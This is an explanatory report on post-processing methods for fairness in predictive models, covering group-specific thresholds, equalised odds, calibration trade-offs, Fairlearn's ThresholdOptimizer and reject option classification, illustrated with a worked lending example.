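# Post-processing predicted scores for fairness: group thresholds, reject option classification and the access they need

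## What does it mean to make a model's decisions fair after it has been trained?

In algorithmic fairness, post-processing means changing how a predictive model's outputs are turned into decisions, without changing the model. Banks, hospitals, schools and courts use such models to give each person a score, which they usually read as the probability of some outcome, such as repaying a loan. Someone must then decide how high the score must be for a person to get the loan, the treatment or the school place, and post-processing changes this step. Its two best-known forms are threshold adjustment, which sets the required score separately for each group, such as each race or sex, and reject option classification, which changes the decisions in uncertain cases according to group.

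In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed different thresholds for different groups in educational testing, so that the share of each group selected would match the share that would succeed (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, *Classification*). Machine learning researchers took up the approach in 2012, when Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced reject option classification. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) then gave a general procedure for choosing group thresholds, along with two fairness criteria, equalised odds and equal opportunity, that remain among the most widely used.

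### Thresholds, and three places to intervene

Institutions usually turn scores into decisions with a threshold, giving the favourable decision to everyone who scores above it. If the score is the true probability of repayment, a threshold of one half makes the fewest mistakes, as Barocas and colleagues show, because it approves exactly the people who are more likely to repay than to default. Few lenders would want that threshold, since a default costs far more than a repaid loan earns. If it costs six times as much, the ratio Barocas and colleagues use for illustration, a loan to someone with score s earns 1 with probability s and loses 6 with probability 1 − s, so the lender breaks even at s = 6/7, or about 0.86. The right threshold therefore depends on the costs of mistakes, which the score does not include.

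Researchers sort methods for reducing unfairness by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some past cases more weight or by relabelling cases close to the line between acceptance and refusal. In-processing changes the training itself. One version trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the guess is right. Post-processing changes only the scores or decisions, after training is over. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications on such methods. They counted 212 that used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some publications combining several.

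Post-processing is the least studied of the three approaches, but it requires the least from the institution. Pre-processing and in-processing both require access to the training pipeline. Narla (2026) observes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that an organisation often lacks this access when a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or supplies predictions through an interface. But in-processing can search for the most accurate model that meets the fairness criterion, whereas post-processing has to work with the scores the finished model produces.

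### An example lender

To illustrate the definitions, we can imagine a lender with 1,000 applicants from group A, 1,000 from group B, and a model that produces only five different scores. The scores are accurate in both groups, so 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay in each. The groups differ only in how many applicants have each score.

| Score | Applicants in A | Repayers in A | Applicants in B | Repayers in B |
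|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 200 | 110 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 | 200 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 675 | 1,000 | 560 |

The share of a group with the good outcome is its base rate, here 67.5% for A and 56% for B. (The example grants the lender something no real lender has, namely knowledge of whether the people it refuses would have repaid.)

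Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. To describe the result, write Y = 1 for an applicant who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults, D = 1 for an approval, S for the score and G for the group. P(… | …) stands for the share of the people described after the bar for whom the statement before the bar holds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves:

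TPR(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

FPR(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

With one threshold at 0.5, the lender gets these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% (800 of 1,000) | 60% (600 of 1,000) |
| True positive rate | 90.4% (610 of 675) | 76.8% (430 of 560) |
| False positive rate | 58.5% (190 of 325) | 38.6% (170 of 440) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 76.25% (610 of 800) | 71.7% (430 of 600) |

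The decisions match the outcomes in 1,445 of the 2,000 cases across both groups, an accuracy of 72.25%. The lender refuses 23.2% of repayers from B but only 9.6% of repayers from A, and it also approves a larger share of defaulters from A than from B. Moving the common threshold changes these gaps but closes them only if the lender approves everyone or no one. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, and the true positive rates would be further apart, at 74.1% and 57.1%. At 0.4, the rates would be much closer, at 97.0% and 92.9%, but the lender would approve 75.4% of A's defaulters and 63.6% of B's.

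"Positive" here means the good outcome and the favourable decision. In models of crime or default, the word often means the bad outcome, which swaps the meanings of the false positive and false negative rates. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

### The criteria

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

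The example lender misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Anyone can check this criterion without knowing who repaid, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, a lender could meet the criterion by choosing carefully among applicants from A and carelessly among those from B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, a lender with perfect foresight, who approved all 675 repayers in A, all 560 in B and nobody else, would violate it.

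Their own criteria allow for that case, because they compare people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires that repayers have the same chance of a loan in either group:

TPR(A) = TPR(B)

Equalised odds, or separation, adds the same requirement for defaulters:

TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B)

The example lender fails equal opportunity by 13.6 points and misses the additional condition on false positive rates by 19.8.

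Researchers disagree about whether such gaps are evidence of unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that accurate scores are expected to produce them whenever risk is distributed differently in the two groups, which statisticians call infra-marginality. The example supports their argument. The lender treats the groups identically at the threshold, giving a loan to everyone with a score of 0.55 and refusing everyone with 0.45. But an error rate averages over all the repayers or all the defaulters in a group, including those far from the threshold, and 53% of A's repayers have the top score of 0.9, compared with 32% of B's. The gap in true positive rates comes entirely from this difference in how scores are distributed. Barocas and colleagues accept the statistics but answer that error rates still matter because they show whom the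 model's mistakes harm. Creditworthy people in B are refused loans more often, and having to report this gives the lender a reason to collect better data about them. Both points seem right, since a gap in error rates is a real burden on one group but poor evidence of how that burden arose.

Calibration within groups concerns the score and not the decision. It requires that a score mean the same thing in every group, and mean what it appears to mean:

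P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

The lender's scores meet this condition exactly because they were constructed to. Real models often come close even when they aren't trained to be fair. For example, Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This tends to happen when the model can infer a person's group from the data, and not otherwise.

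Calibration is also a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank could score applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who give this example, liken it to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit by district.

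### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became public in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and other critics of the report replied that the score predicted equally well for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same records from Broward County, Florida, to trace the dispute to a difference in base rates, since 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

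In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that scores can meet three conditions together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second is that people with the good outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people with the bad outcome. The second and third are the counterpart, for scores, of equal true and false positive rates. The limit applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement.

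A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p. If repayers score x on average and defaulters y, then

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p solves this equation for a given x and y. Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate. The example lender's groups have different base rates, so their average scores differ. Repayers average 0.751 in A and 0.659 in B, and defaulters average 0.518 in A and 0.434 in B.

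Chouldechova proved a companion result about decisions. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who repay. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The factor p/(1 − p) is the ratio of repayers to defaulters, 2.08 in A and 1.27 in B. If the lender equalised both the true positive rate and the repayment rate among approved applicants (predictive parity), the false positive rate in A would have to be 1.63 times the rate in B. No choice of thresholds can avoid this, because the equation follows from counting the people in each cell of a two-by-two table. Calibration alone does not guarantee predictive parity either. The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, yet 76.25% of approved applicants repay in A and 71.7% in B, because a larger share of A's approvals come from the top score.

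Demographic parity and equalised odds collide as well. A group's approval rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so if both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the difference between their approval rates is

(0.675 − 0.56) × (TPR − FPR)

Bargh and colleagues conclude that this quantity can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval, which would make approval no better than random selection at identifying repayers. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) state a general result for scores: when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of calibration, demographic parity at every threshold and equalised odds at every threshold.

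How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the gap in base rates. If the example lender approved 80% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in both groups, which would satisfy equalised odds, it would approve 70.25% of A and 66.8% of B. That gap is about 3.5 points, compared with 20 under a single threshold at 0.5. But 76.9% of approved applicants would repay in A and 67.1% in B, a gap more than twice as large as under the single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the conditions can nearly hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An institution can therefore come close to meeting the conditions if its groups' base rates differ only a little, but hardly at all if they differ a lot.

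Post-processing depends on a case the theorems leave open, in which the scores are calibrated and the decisions satisfy equalised odds. Calibration and equalised odds exclude each other when both apply to the score, as do predictive parity and equalised odds when both apply to the decision. Barocas and colleagues note that their own proof does not cover the mixed case. A lender can keep its calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates, though it will generally have to take the applicant's group into account when turning scores into decisions. Two people with the same score may then get different decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe this as a conflict between group fairness and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions.

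## How are separate thresholds for each group chosen?

To choose group thresholds, an institution takes a sample of past cases, calculates the results of applying each possible threshold to each group, and picks the combination that meets its fairness criterion at the lowest cost. Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to meet because it depends only on approval rates. If the example lender keeps A's threshold at 0.5 and lowers B's to 0.4, it also approves the 200 applicants in B who score 0.45, which raises B's approval rate from 60% to 80%, the same as A's. Of those 200 people, 90 repay and 110 default, so accuracy falls from 72.25% to 71.25%.

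The lender could instead raise A's threshold to 0.6 and approve 60% of each group. It would then refuse another 200 applicants in A, 110 of whom would have repaid. This would satisfy the criterion as well as giving 200 more loans to B does, and accuracy would again be 71.25%.

Equalizing error rates takes more work, because the lender has to consider repayers and defaulters separately. The standard method comes from Hardt and colleagues, who call a new decision rule a derived predictor if it uses only the model's output and the person's group, with a random draw where necessary. The lender needs data on who repaid to set such a rule, but not to apply it. Neither step requires the income, employment history or other information that went into the model.

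### When the model gives only a yes or no

Suppose first that the lender sees only the model's recommendation, which is yes for everyone who scores above 0.5 and no for everyone else. A derived rule then consists of four numbers. Let a₁ be the chance of a loan for applicants in A with a yes, and a₀ the chance for those with a no, with b₁ and b₀ the same for B. Using the lender's original error rates,

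TPR(A) = 0.904·a₁ + 0.096·a₀

FPR(A) = 0.585·a₁ + 0.415·a₀

TPR(B) = 0.768·b₁ + 0.232·b₀

FPR(B) = 0.386·b₁ + 0.614·b₀

Every choice of a₁ and a₀ gives a point for group A on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. These points fill a four-sided region whose corners correspond to refusing everyone (0, 0), approving everyone (1, 1), following the model, and doing the opposite of its recommendation. Group B has its own region. Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived rule can reach every point in these regions and none outside them. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender has to choose a point where the two regions overlap.

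The number of mistakes is 675·(1 − TPR(A)) + 325·FPR(A) + 560·(1 − TPR(B)) + 440·FPR(B). Both this total and the two equalities that define equalised odds are linear in the four unknowns. The lender's problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

In the example, the best solution refuses a random 9% of the people in A whom the model would approve. In B, it keeps all the model's approvals and also approves a random 24% of the people the model would refuse. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 82.3% and a false positive rate of 53.2%, and accuracy drops to 68.7%. Accuracy drops this far partly because the lender can't tell a refused applicant with a score of 0.45 from one with 0.2, so it gives some of the extra loans to people who will probably default.

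### When the model gives a score

With a score, the lender can choose whom to add or remove. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and plotting these pairs gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

| Lowest score approved | FPR in A | TPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.3% | 53.3% | 4.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.7 | 30.8% | 74.1% | 18.2% | 57.1% |
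| 0.55 | 58.5% | 90.4% | 38.6% | 76.8% |
| 0.45 | 75.4% | 97.0% | 63.6% | 92.9% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires two points at the same height, one on each curve. If the score is continuous, so that practically no two people tie, the true positive rate rises smoothly as the threshold falls. The lender can then reach any target rate exactly with one threshold per group and no randomness. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss of the best rule is a convex function of the target rate, so it has a single valley. The lender can therefore find the best target quickly with a ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining range.

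Equalised odds is harder because the two groups must also match on the false positive rate. Changing a threshold only moves a group along its own ROC curve, so two fixed thresholds can produce the same pair of rates only where the curves cross. The curves may not cross between the endpoints, or may cross only where the lender would make many mistakes. At B's original false positive rate of 38.6%, for example, the true positive rate is 78.7% on A's curve and 76.8% on B's. To match the groups at that false positive rate, the lender has to bring A below its curve.

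The lender can do this with a lottery between two thresholds. Everyone in A above the higher threshold gets a loan, everyone below the lower one is refused, and those in between get a loan with some fixed probability. The resulting error rates are a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so they lie on a straight line between two points on the curve, beneath the curve itself. By varying the thresholds and the probability, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance.

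Thresholds cannot raise a group above its ROC curve, so at each false positive rate, the best true positive rate available under equalised odds is that of the group with the lower curve. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the institution can recover its losses only by improving its predictions for the group it predicts worst.

### The example lender under each criterion

The example lender has only five scores, so many applicants tie, and it needs a lottery even to achieve equal opportunity. One solution keeps A's threshold at 0.5 and approves everyone in B who scores above 0.5, plus a random 84.5% of those in B who score 0.45. This raises B's true positive rate to A's 90.4%.

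For equalised odds, the most accurate solution is a point where the curves cross, with a false positive rate of about 0.618 and a true positive rate of about 0.917. To reach it, the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Among applicants who score 0.45, it approves about 93% in B and 20% in A, so an applicant with that score is more than four times as likely to get a loan in B as in A.

| | Approval rate (A / B) | TPR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) | Accuracy |
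|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 80% / 60% | 90.4% / 76.8% | 58.5% / 38.6% | 72.25% |
| Demographic parity | 80% / 80% | 90.4% / 92.9% | 58.5% / 63.6% | 71.25% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 76.9% | 90.4% / 90.4% | 58.5% / 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Equalised odds | 82.0% / 78.6% | 91.7% / 91.7% | 61.8% / 61.8% | 71.2% |

Each of the three criteria lowers accuracy by about one percentage point here, and all three rules in the table help B by approving more of its applicants. For equal opportunity, a program that maximised accuracy would instead leave B as it was and lower A's true positive rate to 76.8%, by refusing five-sixths of A's applicants who score 0.55. This would add about a quarter of one correct decision per 2,000. About 92 repayers in A would lose their loans, whereas under the rule in the table about 76 more repayers in B would get one.

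The lender has a much stronger incentive to refuse people when defaults are expensive. Suppose again that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Without a fairness criterion, the lender would approve only applicants with a score of 0.9, for a profit of 180 (counting each repaid loan as 1). The most profitable way to meet either equal opportunity or demographic parity is to refuse some of A's top-scoring applicants at random and give group B no additional loans. For equal opportunity, the lender refuses about 40% of those applicants, which reduces profit to 132. For demographic parity, it refuses half of them, which reduces profit to 120.

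Under equalised odds, the lender moves to another point where the curves cross, with a false positive rate of 9.5% and a true positive rate of 41.3%. It then refuses 23% of A's applicants with a score of 0.9 and approves 37% of B's with a score of 0.7, for a profit of 73. An institution that wants to expand access therefore has to include that goal in its objective or constraints, because the criteria alone do not require it.

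### Why thresholds are usually the best rule

A lender could meet the same criteria with rules more complicated than a threshold for each group, such as approving some people with middling scores and refusing some with high ones. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that under several criteria the lender would gain nothing from such rules. They studied the detention of defendants before trial, but the argument also applies to loans. Without a fairness criterion, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone at the break-even score.

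Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. At any given rate, the lender does best to approve the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay, since any other selection of the same size would replace one of them with someone less likely to repay. This is the same as setting a threshold on the probability of repayment in each group, and the thresholds generally differ between groups.

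The proof for equal false positive rates shows how to improve any rule that doesn't use a single threshold within each group. Such a rule must approve some people with low probabilities of repaying while refusing others in the same group with higher ones. For example, it might approve three people with a probability of 0.3 and refuse seven with a probability of 0.7. The lender can expect 2.1 defaults and 0.9 repayments from the three. If it approves the seven instead, expected defaults stay at 2.1, so the false positive rate does not change, but expected repayments rise to 4.9. The lender can repeat such exchanges until the rule is a single threshold within each group. For equal opportunity, exchanges that hold expected repayments constant and reduce expected defaults lead to the same result.

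Corbett-Davies and colleagues also cover conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of previous convictions. The best rule then has a separate threshold for each group at each level of that factor. Their theorem still holds if the false positive rates may differ by a set margin, or if the institution can make only a fixed number of favourable decisions. It assumes that the scores are true probabilities and that there are no ties. It counts only immediate costs and benefits, so it doesn't show whether a rule is best when its effects on later applicants or on a neighbourhood are included.

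The theorem does not extend to equalised odds, which can require lotteries. For that criterion, Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about a person, including group, then the best possible rule uses only the score and the group. A lender could replace any rule that uses the full application with one that does equally well using only the score and the group. For each applicant, the lender would draw at random another person with the same score and group, and apply the original rule to that person's details. Applicants with the same score and group are equally likely to repay, so the substitution leaves every error rate unchanged.

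Real scores are estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. At a given threshold, the real and ideal scores may place different shares of a group's repayers above it, and different shares of its defaulters. Let d be the largest such difference over all thresholds and both groups. With suitably scaled costs, the expected cost of the derived rule exceeds that of the ideal rule by at most 2√2·d. If d is 0.05, the bound allows an excess of up to 0.14 per person, which is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the real score approaches the ideal one.

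### What thresholds cannot equalise

Group thresholds are much less suited to predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group. When scores are calibrated, this rate is the average score of the people approved. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) show in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that in some cases no rule based on score and group can equalise it. For example, if the model gives everyone in a group that group's base rate as their score, approved applicants from the group repay at the base rate whomever the lender selects.

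If the same scores occur in both groups, as they do for the example lender, group thresholds can equalise the rate at any level between the higher base rate and the top score. The group with fewer high scores then tends to face the stricter threshold. To raise B's rate from 71.7% to A's 76.25%, the lender would have to refuse about 65% of B's applicants who score 0.55 while still approving all of A's applicants with that score, and B's approval rate would fall from 60% to 47%. Canetti and colleagues found the same pattern in the COMPAS scores, where equalising this rate led to a more permissive rule for white defendants than for black defendants.

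Under predictive parity, a lender may have to refuse some of a group's best applicants. Approving everyone in A gives a repayment rate of 67.5%, and every ordinary threshold gives a higher one, so a lender that wanted a rate of 60% in both groups would have to do this in A. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that a threshold in each group is still the best rule under predictive parity. But in one group it may be an upper threshold, which means the institution approves the people below it and refuses those above. Whether this happens depends on the distribution of scores and on the costs of mistakes.

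In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the result to a large family of fairness measures and to partial fairness, where an institution narrows a gap without closing it. Their measures can account for how a decision affects people, such as a treatment that may help patients who have a disease and harm those who don't. They find that the best compromises between usefulness and fairness always consist of group thresholds on the true probability. Some of these are again upper thresholds, but under demographic parity they are always ordinary lower thresholds.

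The result applies however the institution builds its system, as long as it can treat the groups differently. In one example, a model trained with a fairness objective ended up applying a different threshold to each group even though it had no access to the group label. In this sense, any efficient method for pursuing these criteria will tend towards group thresholds, even if it doesn't set them explicitly.

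An institution may also want refused applicants to have the same default rate in each group. Canetti and colleagues prove that thresholds can't always equalise both this rate and the repayment rate among approved applicants. Their example is a model that is almost perfect for one group but gives nearly everyone in the other a score of 0.5. They get round this by setting two thresholds per group and having the system abstain between them, passing those cases to a person. The institution can then equalise both rates among the automated decisions. More elaborate versions also equalise true and false positive rates among those decisions, sometimes by referring cases in which the model is confident. The impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including the decisions people make.

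### Keeping the scores calibrated

Group thresholds change the decisions but not the scores. Some systems, however, deliver the score itself, as when a judge receives a risk estimate and decides what to do with it. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) investigated how far post-processing can equalise errors in the scores while keeping them calibrated within groups. They define a score's false positive rate as the average score of defaulters, and its false negative rate as 1 minus the average score of repayers. When groups have different base rates, calibrated scores can't equalise both rates unless prediction is perfect. An institution can therefore equalise only one measure of error, either one of the two rates or a weighted sum of them.

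Their method, often called calibrated equalised odds, starts with the group that has the lower error. It replaces the scores of a randomly chosen share α of that group with the group's base rate. Calibration survives, because a random selection of people has the outcome at the base rate. If e₁ is the error in the other group, e₂ the error in this one, and e₀ the error this group would have if everyone in it received the base rate as their score, then

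α = (e₁ − e₂)/(e₀ − e₂)

To equalise the average scores of its defaulters, 0.518 in A and 0.434 in B, the example lender would have to replace the scores of about two-thirds of B's applicants with 0.56. This would also reduce the average score of B's repayers from 0.659 to 0.593, further below the 0.751 of A's repayers. The lender could not equalise the averages for repayers instead, because even if every applicant in A received A's base rate of 0.675, A's repayers would still average more than B's.

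Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original scores can't be improved, no other calibrated solution has fewer errors. They find this troubling, because the method worsens predictions for one group without improving them for the other, and it chooses at random whose predictions get worse. On income data, they equalised false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On heart disease data, they equalised a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older adults with little loss of accuracy, since the groups were already close. On the COMPAS data, no solution existed, because matching the false positive rates would have required scores less informative than the base rate. They conclude that an institution may do better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to pursue a compromise.

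### ThresholdOptimizer

Practitioners can apply the method of Hardt and colleagues with ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source Python package Fairlearn. The user supplies a model, a set of cases with outcomes and group labels, a fairness constraint and an objective. By default the tool retrains the model on these cases, so a user who wants to keep the model unchanged has to set `prefit` to true.

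The constraint can be demographic parity (also called selection rate parity), equalised odds, or equality of any one of the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates. Under any of these constraints, the user can maximise accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The user can also choose to maximise the approval rate, the true positive rate or the true negative rate, except under equalised odds.

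For each group, the tool calculates the results of every possible threshold. It then tries a grid of values (1,000 by default) for the rate to be equalised and keeps the one that gives the best overall objective, weighting groups by size. The tool can also be allowed to approve people below a threshold. Fairlearn advises users to inspect any case where this happens, because approving people below a threshold suggests that higher scores don't correspond to better outcomes.

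Until recently, the tool could only target exact equality between groups. According to the release notes for Fairlearn's *v0.13.0*, that version allowed relaxed constraints, so a user can now accept a gap of, say, two percentage points. Equalised odds must still hold exactly. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, dates that release to October 2025 and the next, 0.14.0, to June 2026. The notes for *v0.14.0* list no further change to the tool.

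The tool needs a person's group label to make a prediction, and it usually chooses at random between two thresholds. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, it predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients, with equal true positive rates for men and women. It predicts readmission for every woman who scores above 0.110 and for 37% of women who score between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the thresholds are 0.099 and 0.104, and only 0.2% of those in between receive a positive prediction, so randomness affects few people and almost no men.

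Randomisation affects many more patients under equalised odds. When a group's ROC curve lies above the others, the tool lowers it by ignoring the score in some cases and making a random prediction instead. In the guide's example with racial groups, this happens to 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. Each of these patients has a 51.1% chance of a positive prediction. Fairlearn warns that this amounts to "leveling down", which lowers performance for the better-served group without helping anyone else, and that random predictions are unacceptable in some applications.

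## How does reject option classification work?

Reject option classification changes decisions only for people whose scores are close to one half, without using random draws. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed it in 2012, and *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) extended it and tested it on more data. An institution that knows each person's group and has named one group as disadvantaged can apply the method to any model that gives scores. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of an Ontario college's early warning system, applied it as a separate step after training.

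Let p be a person's score, read as the probability of the good outcome, and let θ be a number between 0.5 and 1. The person falls in the critical region if

max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ

The left-hand side is the probability of the more likely outcome, so it is high for confident predictions and close to 0.5 for uncertain ones. If θ is 0.6, the critical region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The institution gives the favourable decision to everyone in this region who belongs to the disadvantaged group, and the unfavourable decision to everyone else in the region. It applies the usual threshold of one half to scores outside the region.

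Papers define θ differently. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018), for example, defines it as the distance from 0.5 to the edge of the region, so a θ of 0.1 there is the same as 0.6 in this report.

### Bias near the decision boundary

Kamiran and colleagues designed the method for training data that record biased decisions. They imagine a decision-maker who first judges an applicant's merit, m, and then adds a fixed amount b for someone from the favoured group or subtracts it for someone from the disadvantaged group. The final decision depends on the biased score

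m* = m ± b

A small, constant bias against a group changes decisions only near the threshold. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores above 0.5, and bias lowers each woman's score by b = 0.05. A woman whose merit is 0.53 gets a score of 0.48, so the university rejects her. A woman whose merit is 0.9 gets a score of 0.85 and is still admitted.

If the university knew everyone's biased score, it could undo the bias exactly by admitting women above 0.5 − b and men above 0.5 + b. Reject option classification does the same when θ is 0.5 + b. However, a model's score only roughly approximates m*, and the size of the bias is usually unknown. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from unbiased data, if any exist, or asking an expert to examine cases near the decision boundary.

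This reasoning suits hiring or admissions data, where the model learns to imitate past decisions. It is much weaker when the model predicts an outcome such as repayment. The example lender's scores are accurate in both groups, so there is no hidden penalty to remove. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the boundary as where disparities in misclassification are concentrated, but whether this is true depends on the data. Bias can also be large enough to push qualified people far below the boundary, and the method does not change those confident refusals.

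### What θ means as a cost

Kamiran and colleagues also interpret the method as a change in the costs of mistakes. For the disadvantaged group, suppose a wrongful refusal costs θ/(1 − θ) and a wrongful approval costs 1. Refusing someone with score p has an expected cost of p·θ/(1 − θ), and approving them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Approval is cheaper when

1 − p < p·θ/(1 − θ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − θ and cancelling the terms in pθ leaves p > 1 − θ.

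For the favoured group, the losses are reversed. A wrongful approval has a loss of θ/(1 − θ) and a wrongful refusal has a loss of 1, so approval has the lower expected loss only when p > θ.

At θ = 0.6, the more serious mistake counts 1.5 times as much as the other. The ratio rises to 2.3 at θ = 0.7 and 9 at θ = 0.9. An institution that chooses θ = 0.9 treats one wrongful refusal in the disadvantaged group as equal to nine wrongful approvals there, and for everyone else it treats one wrongful approval as equal to nine wrongful refusals. Few institutions would choose those weights if asked directly, so it helps to convert θ into this ratio before adopting it.

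### Equivalence to two thresholds

The cost calculation also shows that reject option classification is a form of threshold adjustment. People in the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision if they score above 1 − θ, while people in the other group need a score above θ. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the method as two group thresholds that equalise approval rates while staying as close as possible to 0.5.

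General threshold adjustment lets the institution choose the two thresholds independently. In reject option classification, it chooses only θ, and the thresholds must lie at equal distances on either side of one half. This restriction does no harm in one important case. Suppose a lender wants demographic parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, and its scores are accurate and continuous. Let t_A and t_B be the thresholds for groups A and B, and N_A and N_B the numbers of applicants in each.

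Approving one more applicant in B, at the threshold, loses 1 − 2t_B correct decisions on average, since a refusal would have been right with probability 1 − t_B and an approval is right with probability t_B. Refusing one more applicant in A loses 2t_A − 1. The extra approval narrows the gap in approval rates by 1/N_B, and the extra refusal narrows it by 1/N_A. At the best pair of thresholds, the two ways of narrowing the gap cost the same per point:

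N_B(1 − 2t_B) = N_A(2t_A − 1)

If the groups are the same size, this gives t_A + t_B = 1, the pair of thresholds that reject option classification produces. If A is twice as large as B, B's threshold should move twice as far from one half as A's, and a symmetrical region loses more accuracy than necessary. Kamiran and colleagues argue that, for a given θ, the method reduces accuracy as little as possible. This is true for a given number of changed decisions, but for a given reduction in the gap only if the groups are the same size.

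Centring the region on 0.5 also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the institution the same. If defaults are so expensive that the lender breaks even at a score of 0.86, a region centred on 0.5 would lead it to reconsider people it should clearly refuse.

### The example lender

At θ = 0.6, the example lender's critical region contains the applicants who score 0.55 and 0.45. The lender therefore refuses the 200 applicants in A who score 0.55 and approves the 200 in B who score 0.45. Either change alone would have achieved demographic parity. Together, they bring approval rates to 60% for A and 80% for B, reversing the original 20-point gap. Accuracy falls from 72.25% to 70.25%, about twice the loss from achieving demographic parity with separately chosen thresholds.

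Other values of θ don't help:

| θ | Scores in the critical region | Approval rate (A / B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 80% / 60% | 72.25% |
| 0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | 60% / 80% | 70.25% |
| 0.7 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | 40% / 80% | 66.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | 40% / 100% | 60.25% |
| 0.9 | All | 0% / 100% | 44.25% |

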